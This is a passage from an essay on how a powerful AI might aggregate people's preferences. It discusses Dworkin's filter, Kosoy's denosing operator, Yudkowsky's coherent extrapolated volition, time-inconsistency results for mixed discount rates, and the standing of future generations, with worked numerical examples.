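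The filter also stops the ban on gay sex and the punishment of the hated person, but it removes too much else. A father's wish that his daughter recover from an illness is external, and so is an abolitionist's wish that slavery end. Every preference in the example of farming and wilderness is external too, so the AI would have nothing to add up in that case.

A defender can reply that altruistic preferences are redundant when their beneficiaries have standing. The daughter wants to recover, and the AI already counts that. Counting her father's wish as well would give children with loving parents more weight than orphans. This is a good answer for the daughter, and for enslaved people if the AI counts them. It fails for chickens if they don't have standing, because the filter also discards the objections of the only people who would object on their behalf. A designer who adopts Dworkin's filter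 therefore has to be much more careful in deciding who has standing.

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. It differs from a bill of rights, which counts every preference but forbids certain results. One of Goodin's grounds for laundering is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish the craving away, and an AI that ignored the craving would be siding with the smoker. Altruists mostly approve of their altruism, so the filter would keep it. But people who want to ban gay sex mostly approve of that preference too. A gay man who grew up among them may wish he didn't desire men, and the filter would then remove his desire and keep their objection to it.

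### Denosing

Kosoy's own proposal, which she called a "denosing" operator, avoids judging motives. It changes each person's utility function so that other people's experiences no longer affect it. In symbols, person *i*'s new utility is

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum, over all possible x′, of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y).

Here xᵢ is everything person *i* ever experiences, x₋ᵢ is what everyone else experiences, and y is anything else *i* cares about that nobody observes directly, such as the state of a forest that no one visits. The operator leaves xᵢ and y unchanged and replaces everyone else's experiences with the ones *i* would like best.

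Suppose Carl gets 10 units of utility from his own comfortable life and loses 3 if other people have gay sex. After denosing, the AI evaluates his utility as if they didn't have gay sex, so he scores 10 either way and no longer has a reason to vote for a ban. A gay couple's wish for a life together concerns their own experiences, so it still counts in full.

Suppose Dana also gets 10 from her own life but loses 8 if her daughter is miserable. The operator evaluates her utility as if her daughter were happy, so she also scores 10 either way. It ignores Dana's love just as it ignores Carl's disgust, and it evaluates an abolitionist's utility as if the enslaved people were already free. Kosoy limits the damage by using denosed preferences only to set a minimum for everyone. People would then bargain from that minimum with their full preferences. Dana's concern for her daughter would count at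 that stage, and Carl could still ask the couple to change, but he could not push them below their minimum.

The operator is less drastic than Dworkin's filter in that it replaces only the experiences of people whom the AI counts. If chickens don't have standing, what happens to them belongs to y, so a wish to protect them survives. This fits the reply that altruism is redundant only when its beneficiaries can speak for themselves. Cruel or controlling wishes about beings without standing also survive.

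Another participant pointed out that a person might want an experience that contains someone else's suffering in full detail, perhaps because he wants to feel everything his enemy feels. The suffering is then part of his own experience, which the operator does not change. Kosoy hoped that a more elaborate mathematical theory could solve this problem, but she did not have one.

The designer would still have to decide how to treat extreme views. Kosoy considered a stronger version for outliers, which also replaces y with whatever they would like best. She was willing to apply it to committed negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering and might therefore prefer that everybody die. The other participant worried that this would also exclude the views of altruists who take the risk of terrible suffering seriously. Whoever sets the limit decides which moral convictions are too strange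 to count, and a designer in 1800 might well have excluded those of the abolitionists.

### Wanting what a wiser self would want

An AI could work out what people would want if they understood more, instead of deleting bad preferences. Harsanyi describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia and asks for an ineffective drug because he wrongly thinks it is the best one. Ron wants the drug in order to get well, so his informed preference is for one that works. Harsanyi thinks ethics should use such informed preferences. He also wants to exclude antisocial preferences, because he does not expect information alone to remove malice.

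Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition takes the idea much further. An AI would act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. It would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed to predict how their wishes would change as they learned, reflected and argued with each other.

The clause about the people we wish we were is meant to deal with hatred. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI finds that Fred simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by the murder, so the AI does not count his decision to kill Steve. Harsanyi would also exclude Fred's malice, but by the designer's standard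 rather than Fred's own.

Three quantities determine how far the AI should trust a prediction like this. Spread is how unpredictable the person's later wishes are. Muddle is how much those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the later wish to the person now. Fred's change of heart about Steve is at a medium distance, because he would need to grow up a good deal before it seemed obvious to him.

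When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI gives more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak or muddled ones, so 10% of humanity could outweigh 60%. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky gives the example of distant future selves who have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously for reasons no one alive could follow. That might be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but it is a poor reason to make them eat it. Where the wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave humanity's options open. If they don't cohere at all, it should stop visibly and safely instead of forcing an answer.

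This procedure is only a starting point, which the extrapolated wishes of humankind could replace. Yudkowsky says in the essay that he was still revising its rules and might abandon the whole idea.

### The case for unpopular but correct values

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an unpopular value can gain support before the AI acts, which can't happen under a weighted sum of present preferences. A slaveholder in 1800 might have believed falsehoods about the people he enslaved, ignored arguments that he couldn't answer, and failed to apply his own religion's teaching about his neighbour. If those errors were corrected in enough slaveholders, abolition would no longer need extra votes. Yudkowsky wants the AI to find the practices that seem as normal today as slavery once did, and suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages may be one.

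He also suggests why kind wishes might prevail over cruel ones. The wishes of people who hate each other cancel out, as with Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King each wished everyone well, so their wishes add up. This argument works when the hatred is mutual, but not when nearly everyone hates the same small group, as in Dai's example, because then the hatred adds up too.

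The proposal gives no extra weight to people who are right. When a reader suggested that a rare individual might have a much better vision than the rest of humanity, Yudkowsky answered that the AI should predict what everyone would want if they were wiser. He disliked weighting people by wisdom because somebody would have to define it. A correct minority therefore prevails only if the AI predicts that others would come to agree with it, or if it cares much more than everyone else about the outcome.

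A minority with good values is at risk if the majority would not come to share them. Yudkowsky considers a population in which only 20% care about being good, even after everyone's values are extrapolated. The other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since only the 20% would object. They might also take away the minority's vote, or make sure that the minority grew up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to add a bill of rights, because he expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

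To explain his refusal, he asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build such an AI and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. He would not want them to build in their own list of unbreakable principles, so he concludes that he shouldn't build in his. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can switch the AI off but can't steer it. This position is consistent, but it is a large gamble. A ban on torturing minds for fun seems much less likely to be one of the three mistakes than most things a programmer might write down.

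### Who does the idealising

Baum's questions of standing and measurement also apply when an AI idealises people's views. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of humans alive when the AI begins and let the majority of their extrapolated views decide whether to include chimpanzees. This is better than asking only the programmers, but it puts chimpanzees in the position enslaved people would have been in if only free people had voted on slavery. Reflection may lead the voters to include chimpanzees, but until it does, the chimpanzees have no vote.

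A designer who wanted to exclude serial killers and other dangerous people from the extrapolation would have to define who they are. Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness to show how much such definitions change. American psychiatrists, for instance, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Before then, a designer who excluded people with mental disorders could have excluded gay people on what looked like expert advice.

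Designers can also idealise people in more than one way. Yudkowsky wants people to reflect together, because he thinks social life makes them nicer. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of history's best moral philosophy. The designer has to choose between these methods and decide how long the reflection should last and what happens to any contradictions that remain. Yudkowsky would let such choices be revised later to fit the extrapolated wishes, but he agrees that different starting points might lead to different final answers.

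Baum doubts that reflection tends to improve people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that it is wrong to have children because coming into existence can harm a person but can't benefit them. If everyone agreed, humanity would die out. Benatar probably didn't think this before he studied philosophy, and Baum concludes that idealising can make views worse.

The example assumes that common sense is right and Benatar is wrong. Most people would agree, but in 1800 many people would also have thought someone wrong for following the idea of human equality to its conclusion. An unwelcome result doesn't by itself show that the reflection went wrong, but a designer still needs some outside standard to test a method of idealising.

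### Whether reflection would lead people to agree

The best case for coherent extrapolated volition requires people to agree a good deal after reflection. *CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reflection tends to reduce agreement, because people's abstract ideals differ more than their everyday practical wishes, and asking people who they wish they were makes them focus on their ideals. One reader suggested first finding what people's present wishes have in common, then extrapolating from that. This would make agreement easier to find, but an AI that had done it in 1800 would have started from a shared view that excluded the views of abolitionists.

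Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would ever reach the correct moral view and also act on it, even in fairly good conditions. People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement is little evidence of what people ultimately want. If one person wants the most pleasure possible and another wants the most satisfied desires, both will support curing diseases. With enough technology for each to pursue their goal fully, the first may choose a state of undifferentiated bliss that contains hardly any desires to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

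Moorhouse and MacAskill question whether past progress on slavery and women's rights shows that people converge on better views over time. They argue that modern people learned their values from the same history they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they approve of where it led. Some of the agreement also came from pressure. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pushed them to, and the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, which shows that people can come to sincerely hold a view their predecessors adopted under pressure.

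The rest of their argument covers both main views about the nature of morality. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. If so, more people might come to agree, but the truth could be strange and demanding. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. People might then avoid learning moral truths that would demand too much of them, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong without having any motive to avoid it. People might then learn the truth and carry on as before, like someone who agrees that they ought to give to charity and still doesn't.

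If there are no such facts, people have less reason to end up with the same beliefs. One person may revise an intuition to fit a simple theory, while another gives up the theory to keep the intuition. Neither has made a factual or logical mistake. Even two people who become classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are most valuable and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. An antirealist could say there is one correct way to reflect, but would then have to explain why anyone who prefers a different way should follow it.

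This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree on the best possible future, which is what Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking about. It is weaker against the more modest parts of Yudkowsky's proposal. People who disagree about which experiences are best can still agree that slavery is wrong, and his AI needs less agreement to prevent things than to bring them about. He also doubts that everyone would arrive at a single grand moral theory. But the argument weakens the hope that an unpopular value will win just because it is correct, since people might reflect for a long time and still not believe it, or believe it and not care.

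Superintelligent advisers might help, but people would choose their own, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. In the 2021 discussion, Dai suggested that people who asked an AI to make them more moral might partly want fewer doubts about what they already believed. An AI that extrapolated such people into who they wished to be would make them harder to persuade. Dai has since written that the problem seems to need a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values, convincing enough for everyone to accept. Dai also suspects that people adopt moral views largely to gain status, which few would admit to an AI.

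## Combining people who discount the future at different rates

People can agree completely about what is good and still disagree about how long to wait for it. A person's discount factor is the number by which she multiplies the value of a benefit for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit worth 1 today is worth 0.9 if it comes in a year and 0.81 if it comes in two. A more patient person has a factor closer to 1.

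An AI would meet differences in patience even if it served a single country or family. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was between people in the same country. Married couples also have reasons to differ. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to have about 50% more years left than he does, which gives her more reason to save.

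### A patient person and an impatient one

Suppose an AI manages a park for Ann, whose discount factor is 0.99, and Bob, whose factor is 0.9. Both get the same utility from the park in any given year, and the AI gives them equal weights. One unit of utility for each of them in year *t* is then worth

(0.99^*t* + 0.9^*t*) / 2

to the pair today. A year's delay lowers this from 1 to 0.945, a discount of 5.5%. By year 50, Ann still values the unit at 0.605, but Bob values it at only 0.005. Ann therefore has about 99% of the weight in a choice between year 50 and year 51, and the pair discounts that year almost as little as she would alone.

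| Year | Ann's share of the remaining weight | Pair's discount over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 99% | 1.1% |

Suppose the AI can give each of them 1 unit in year 50 or 1.03 units in year 51. Today these are worth 0.305 and 0.311 to the pair, so the AI plans to wait. If it then resets the weights to equal in year 50 and discounts only from that date, the immediate unit is worth 1 and the later benefit is worth 1.03 × 0.945 = 0.973, so it gives them the unit immediately. The AI reverses its plan even though Ann prefers to wait on both dates and Bob prefers the earlier unit on both.

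Jackson and Yariv prove that a weighted sum of people's discounted utilities always has a present bias if at least two people with different discount factors have positive weight. A decision maker with a present bias will sometimes choose a smaller benefit now over a larger one later, but choose the larger one if both are delayed by the same amount. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a unit of benefit in year *t* at 1/(1 + *t*). Delaying the benefit from year 0 to year 1 then halves its value, but a one-year delay after year 50 reduces it by less than 2%.

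Equal weights also depend on a choice of units, as in Harsanyi's sum. A benefit of 1 unit every year forever is worth 100 to Ann and 10 to Bob. To make this benefit count equally for both, a designer would have to give Bob ten times Ann's weight at the start. Ann's discounted weight would still catch up with Bob's after about 24 years.

### Why a single discount factor does not work

Jackson and Yariv prove that if people's discount factors differ, any Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless it is dictatorial, meaning that it follows one person's preferences. The AI could avoid the reversal by using one discount factor for the pair in every year, but the method would then be either dictatorial or not Pareto-efficient. Jackson and Yariv also prove that voting produces cyclic rankings unless it is dictatorial or the options are severely restricted.

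The proof starts from a 1960 result by Tjalling Koopmans. Under Jackson and Yariv's definition, a time-consistent decision maker must discount by the same factor every year. If that factor is higher than everyone's, the group will sometimes wait for a larger benefit when all its members would rather have a smaller one now. If it is lower than everyone's, the group will sometimes take the smaller benefit when they would all rather wait. These three plans illustrate the harder case, in which the factor lies between the members' own.

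| Plan | Units in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

In a group of two, one person cares only about year 1 and the other counts all years equally. Both prefer plan B to plan A, but an AI that compromised on a discount factor of 0.5 would choose A. An impatient person will give up benefits in the middle years for more at the start, and a patient person for more at the end, so a plan that moves benefits both ways can please both. An AI using the compromise factor can reject such a plan because that factor puts too much value on the middle years. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such a plan whenever the group's factor differs from every member's.

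The same thing happens to Ann and Bob. Both would give up 1 unit in year 20 for 0.13 units now and 1.2 units in year 50, but an AI that always used their average discount factor of 0.945 would refuse the trade.

Adding a third person with a factor of 0.5 produces the voting cycle. The least and most patient voters prefer B to A, the least patient and middle voters prefer C to B, and the middle and most patient voters prefer A to C. The middle voter's preferences do not settle the outcome because the other two can combine against her.

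"Dictatorial" has a weaker meaning here than in most of social choice theory. As Pakhnin notes, a rule that always follows the person with the median discount factor counts as dictatorial, even though that person differs from group to group. In a voting procedure Pakhnin describes, people vote each year on what fraction of a shared resource to use, foreseeing how later votes will go. If they differ only in patience, the outcome is the median person's favourite plan, which is time-consistent and Pareto-efficient. This is a reasonable way for a large group to manage a fishery, but it ignores how far everyone else is from the median. It also doesn't work for Ann and Bob, because a group of two has no median voter.

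### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose on behalf of others who differ in patience. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices for groups of three. Each choice affected only the pay of someone else in the room.

Nobody had to wait for the money. Tokens of three colours represented benefits at three dates, and each group member's discount factor determined how much each token paid that member. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a blue token paid 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. The subjects saw the resulting payoffs instead of the tokens, but Jackson and Yariv also ran control sessions with tokens and found no statistically significant difference.

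In one choice, the group could have 105 tokens at the first date or 160 at the second. One member had a discount factor of 0.2, another had 0.9, and the third received 80 cents either way.

| Option | Payoffs to the three members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens at date 1 | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens at date 2 | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens at date 2 | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens at date 3 | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

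A planner who cares only about the total takes the sooner tokens in the first pair and the later tokens in the second, as more than a third of the subjects did. Someone who cared only about equality would have taken the sooner tokens both times. Across this and similar pairs, 75% of the 60 subjects showed a present bias and only one was consistent. The rest showed either the opposite bias or no single pattern. Just under a third of subjects chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also disliked unequal payoffs.

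The experiment supports the prediction about how people weigh others' interests on a single occasion, but it doesn't show that they would abandon a plan. Millner and Heal (2018) point out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that testing this would require letting the group receive its first benefits and then asking the planner to choose again.

Groups that make their own decisions may also behave differently from a lone planner. Pakhnin cites an experiment with 60 people in which groups of five, deciding by majority vote, made the patient choice 80.6% of the time, compared with 42.3% for individuals. The groups' choices also fitted a constant discount factor better than the individuals' choices did. Pakhnin warns against comparing these results directly with the theory, because group members could exchange information and may have thought differently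 about a shared decision.

### Keeping the original weights or resetting them

Millner and Heal mainly object to the theorem's definition of time consistency, which they say combines two other properties. A decision maker is *stationary* if, on any given date, delaying two options by the same amount never changes which one it prefers. It is *time-invariant* if delaying the decision and both options by the same amount never changes which one it prefers. Anyone with both properties is time-consistent, but a decision maker can also be time-consistent without having either.

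A sum that counts both Ann and Bob cannot be stationary, since its yearly discount falls from 5.5% towards 1%. It can still be time-consistent if the AI keeps using the sum it started with. If wᵢ is person *i*'s original weight and βᵢ is that person's discount factor, the weight on what happens to them from year τ onwards is

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢβᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼβⱼ^τ.

In year 50 this gives Ann a weight of about 0.99 and Bob about 0.01. Waiting a year for 1.03 units is then worth 1.02 to the pair, so the AI waits as planned. These weights are fixed in the sense that the AI keeps to its original sum, but Bob has less and less influence on new decisions.

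An AI that is consistent in this way makes choices that depend on the date. Offered 1 unit now or 1.03 units a year later, it takes the 1 unit in year 0 but waits in year 50, although nothing about Ann, Bob or the offer has changed. An AI that resets the weights treats every year alike but doesn't carry out its plans. The theorem therefore leaves designers to choose between carrying out plans and treating every year alike, though its wording doesn't make this clear.

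*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) derives the same rule for AI agents. An agent whose rewards depend only on its present situation cannot combine different discount factors consistently, but it can if it stores one extra number per person, recording how far each person's weight has shrunk.

The designer can't learn which method to use from Ann's and Bob's choices. Bob may care about his lifetime total, in which early benefits count for more, or only about what is still to come. Either way, he ranks his possible futures in the same order, because he cannot change the past. Choosing the weights is therefore a moral decision.

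Millner and Heal give the example of Ada and Bertha, identical twins who unexpectedly inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each of them half and returns ten years later to find that Ada has spent far more of her money than Bertha has. If the planner resets the weights, she takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. The example is persuasive, but it depends on Ada having already had her share and on an obvious starting date, the day of the inheritance.

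There is some evidence that families change the weight they give each member's preferences in this way. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending that rejected a single discount factor with fixed weights but found considerable support for weights that shift over time as the formula predicts.

### Who gains from each method

With fixed weights, more patient people get most of the income in later years. Suppose Ann and Bob, who both have logarithmic utility, divide a constant yearly income. If they start with equal weights, Bob gets half the income in year 0, 28% in year 10 and less than 1% in year 50. He never gets more than Ann, so he has no larger early share to make up for the smaller later one. If he starts with ten times her weight, he gets 91% at first, about half in year 24 and 8% in year 50. This second division is much closer to the case of the twins, and a market would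 produce it if Ann and Bob each started with half the wealth.

Bob's share approaches zero in both cases. Pakhnin notes that in standard models every Pareto-efficient division of private goods eventually leaves everyone but the most patient person with almost nothing, even if the differences in patience are tiny. Bob still benefits from a shared good such as the park, but the AI increasingly manages it on Ann's timetable.

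Resetting the weights has the opposite effect. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, imagine an AI agent that runs a hotel for two owners. Each earns $3 million a year. Expanding the hotel would cost each of them $1 million in the year it happened, then raise their earnings to $6 million a year. The patient owner has a discount factor of 2/3 and the impatient one 1/3. From their formula, the value of each plan in millions of dollars is:

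| When the hotel expands | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

With fixed weights, the AI waits two years and then expands. It has to keep track of the year, because the hotel looks the same in year 2 as in year 0. With reset weights, it faces the same table every year, so it always plans to expand in two years and never does. The impatient owner gets his favourite outcome and the patient owner gets her least favourite, although the AI gave them equal weights at every step. Foreseeing the problem doesn't help unless the AI can commit to a plan in advance, because expanding at once scores less than never expanding.

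Pitis gives an example in which resetting leads to a poor result for the two aims combined. An agent values play with a discount factor of 0.5 and work with a factor of 0.9. Playing today and working every day after that scores 3.20, working from today scores 3.00, and always playing scores 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation, so it ends up always playing.

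These examples favour fixed weights, but they assume that people's preferences stay the same. Preferences may change over decades, and an AI that kept to its first plan would then be serving wishes that people no longer had. Pitis thinks this is a strong case against full time consistency over long periods, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the AI mixes its existing weights with a small proportion of new ones, so that old preferences gradually count for less.

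If we rescale Ann's and Bob's inherited weights each year to add up to 1, then replace 10% of the total with fresh, equal weights, Bob's weight settles at about 32% instead of falling towards zero. That is still enough to make the AI take the 1 unit in year 50. With only 2% fresh weights, his weight settles near 10% and the AI waits. The compromise reduces the conflict without removing it, and somebody has to choose the percentage. It can leave the value of the original plan almost unchanged. In a version of Pitis's example in which the agent comes to value occasional play, renewing 2% of the weights at each step lowers the plan's value, as judged at the start, from 3.200 to 3.198.

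Another way to resolve the conflict is to give everyone the same discount factor. Part of a person's impatience may come from expecting to die soon or from doubting that a promised benefit will arrive. An AI could treat these as questions of fact and use its own estimates. If these beliefs accounted for the whole difference between Ann and Bob, the conflict would disappear. But if Bob simply prefers to have things sooner, the AI would replace his preference with one that its designer thought better. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference but leaves it for later work.

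An early online proposal for coherent extrapolated volition would, in effect, reset the weights as the population changes. In 2100, the AI would act mainly on the wishes of people alive then. It would give some attention to 2110, because those people would care about it, but little to 2200 until 2180 or 2190.

Millner and Heal think something similar describes how successive generations are likely to behave. In their example, a country discovers a huge oil deposit, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. They don't claim the country ought to decide this way, and Feng and Ke, whose work Pakhnin reviews, would have the planner count later generations' preferences from the start. Letting the people of each period decide for themselves works for decisions that can safely be postponed. But if the people of 2100 extract all the oil, the AI can't restore it for the people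 of 2190.

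## Future people and the few who value the far future

If people in 2100 use up the oil, people in 2190 cannot object in time, and nobody alive today can ask them what they want. If an AI adds up only the preferences of living people, future people count only as far as living people care about them.

Suppose an AI maximizes the total utility of 100 living people and can adopt a plan that gives each of them 1 unit but takes 1 unit from each of 1,000 later people. Twenty of the living care about later generations, and each of the twenty loses 0.002 units for every unit that a later person loses. They lose 2 units each, or 40 in total, so the plan still raises the total by 60 and the AI adopts it. If all 100 cared that much, the plan would lower the total by 100 and the AI would reject it. An AI that also counted the 1,000 later people directly would reject the plan even if no living person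 cared about them, because the total would fall by 900.

### Counting only the people alive at the launch

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed the denosing operator, would give standing only to people who are alive when the AI starts. She argued in the 2021 discussion that an AI can identify and keep track of existing people but not future people, and that whoever launches the AI needs only existing people to agree to it. She added that if existing people want later generations to do well, the AI will act on that wish along with their others.

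Future people are hard to identify, but a designer could use a proxy for their preferences, as one would for a toddler's, by assuming that they will want roughly what people want now. A harder problem is that the AI's own decisions affect who will exist. If it counted everyone who would ever live, it might raise its score by creating people who are easy to please, and a group that wanted more influence could have more children or make more copies of itself. Counting only the living prevents both.

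The need for consent explains why the living might accept such a rule, but it doesn't make it fair. For example, the free citizens of 1800 could have launched an AI without the consent of the people they enslaved. Later generations will live with most of the results of a powerful AI's decisions, and Kosoy's rule protects them only if the living want it to. She thought the AI could at least give every living person a private utopia. Dai asked whether the owners of these utopias might create low-status people to dominate. Kosoy agreed that they could and that this might be bad, but she still preferred such a future to one in which an AI with alien goals kills everyone.

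### How much the living care

In 2023, Matthew Barnett predicted that if developers learn to make AI do what people want, people will use it mainly to increase their own consumption. He cited the median American household's spending in 2019, when most of the money went on things like housing, utilities and vehicles, and only 3.1% on voluntary gifts and charity. AI may make people far richer, but people today are already many times richer than their ancestors and still spend mostly on themselves, their families and their friends. Many meat eaters privately dislike animal suffering and eat meat anyway. Barnett expects people to settle other star systems for the return on their investment.

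These spending figures are better evidence about how people treat strangers than about how they treat the next generation. They include what parents spend on their children in ordinary consumption, although this is the main way most people provide for the future. Someone who gives nothing to charity might also vote for a policy that makes everyone contribute, since one household's gift achieves so little. The example of meat is harder to dismiss, because it shows people acting against a concern they say they have.

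Dai replied that people may satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily once everyone is much richer. Most spending would then serve "scalable" moral values, which can always use more resources. Suppose a woman's utility from spending on herself is the natural logarithm of the amount in millions of dollars, and every million she gives to a moral cause adds 0.01 to her utility. She does best by keeping the first $100 million and giving away the rest, so she would give nothing if she had $50 million and 99% if she had $10 billion.

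Barnett answered that it is very unclear whether selfish wants can ever be satisfied in this way, since people don't obviously give away a larger share of their income than their poorer ancestors did. But a population of people like this woman would show the same pattern as long as nobody had reached $100 million. Ordinary households therefore can't settle the question, and billionaires are a better test. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill put total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

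Selfish wants can also be linear in resources. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies or build grander monuments than a rival's. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to spend a larger share of their resources on altruistic aims as they get richer, but they don't think this is a strong reason to expect most resources to go to those aims. Values that scale with resources also need not be kind. Dai was less worried about selfishness than about people making moral and philosophical mistakes. A rich population with a mistaken ideology could spend nearly everything on it.

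### Letting later people into the decision

Living people who care about the far future could give later people a say. Joe Collman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, imagined that 90% of people want to admit future people to later rounds of bargaining over what the AI does. The other 10% agree only if they keep their own power in every round. Collman worried that people who share power would keep losing it to people who don't, until the second group had nearly all of it. Later people would then be unable to change the future's course, although 90% of the original population wanted them to be able to.

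Whether this happens depends on the newcomers. Suppose that in each round, the people willing to share give half their power to newcomers. If all the newcomers are also willing to share, the original 10% who refuse keep 10% of the power forever. But if one newcomer in ten refuses, the power held by those willing to share shrinks by 5% a round. The refusers have a majority after 12 rounds and about 93% of the power after 50. Collman thought that a designer who wanted future people to have an equal footing might therefore have to build it in from the start.

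Kosoy answered that the 10% would keep their 10%, which seemed to her an acceptable concession for their cooperation. She added that people in her proposal bargain only once and the result is permanent, with later rounds only if the first bargain creates them. Collman then largely withdrew the objection, reasoning that the first bargain should lead to a better way of sharing power if one existed, and that building in one the 10% would reject would lose their consent anyway.

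This is a good answer to the worry about gradual drift, since the 90% could foresee the drift and bargain for limits on it. But it has the living decide everything at the launch. They would arrange things well for later people only if they were willing to give something up to do so, and Barnett's evidence gives some reason to doubt that they would be.

### Giving later generations their own weight

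An AI could instead count later generations directly, using its best guess about what they will want. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2000) argues that a benevolent planner who counts later generations directly will generally put more weight on future consumption than a representative living person does.

*Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) shows that outcomes can be very bad if a planner counts only the first generation, even when parents care about their children. In the model, total resources are constant, and families' needs vary in ways that only they can observe. The planner would like to give more to families with urgent needs, but any family could claim to have them. To discourage false claims, the planner requires a family that takes more now to accept less later. Ferriere (2012), in a presentation of the same name, explains that the planner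 does best to make these rewards and penalties permanent, because that spreads their effect over time. Descendants therefore inherit all their ancestors' rewards and penalties.

Suppose, to simplify, that each family's share of resources rises or falls by half in every generation, with equal probability. The average share doesn't change, but a family that has had one rise and one fall has 75% of its original share. After ten rises and ten falls, it has less than 6%. In the full model, inequality grows without limit and every family's consumption tends towards zero, while a shrinking fraction of families holds almost everything at any given time. Economists call this immiseration. This outcome is efficient from the first generation's point of view because they discount what happens to their distant descendants.

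The result changes if the planner gives later generations any weight of their own. In a version with two generations, a parent's utility is U(c₀) + βU(c₁), where c₀ is the parent's consumption, c₁ is the child's, and β measures how much the parent cares about the child. If the planner adds the child's own utility with a weight of α, the total is

U(c₀) + (β + α)U(c₁).

If β is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the child's consumption counts for 0.7 instead of 0.5. In the full model, this extra weight makes families' fortunes drift back towards the middle, and no family stays trapped in misery. An earlier version of the paper, Farhi and Werning's *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation* (2005), finds that the planner could achieve this with an income tax and a progressive estate tax, under which luckier parents pay higher rates on what they leave to their children.

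Immiseration depends on the planner being unable to see what people need, so an AI that could see those needs directly would have no reason to use such rewards and penalties. The model is still a warning, because a plan can be efficient for everyone alive at the start, who all care about their children, and yet ruin nearly all their descendants.

Eden (2024) argues in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* that parents' love for their children gives the children's consumption much less of an advantage once every generation has its own weight. Suppose every generation has a weight of 1 and cares half as much about its children's consumption as about its own. If the AI counts only parents and children, the children's consumption gets a weight of 1.5, because their parents care about it too, and the parents' gets 1. If the AI also counts the grandparents' preferences,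 the parents' consumption gets 1.5 as well, and the children's advantage over them disappears.

The cancellation is exact when the population grows at a constant rate, and Eden finds that it nearly holds for realistic growth too. If so, how much the living care about their descendants matters a great deal to an AI that counts only the living, but very little to one that gives weight to all generations. Giving weight to all generations requires counting the wishes of the dead, which many people would resist. Eden replies that a planner that could make binding promises would end up counting those wishes anyway. If it promised grandparents that their children would do well, it would still be keeping that promise after the grandparents died.

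### How patient the AI would have to be

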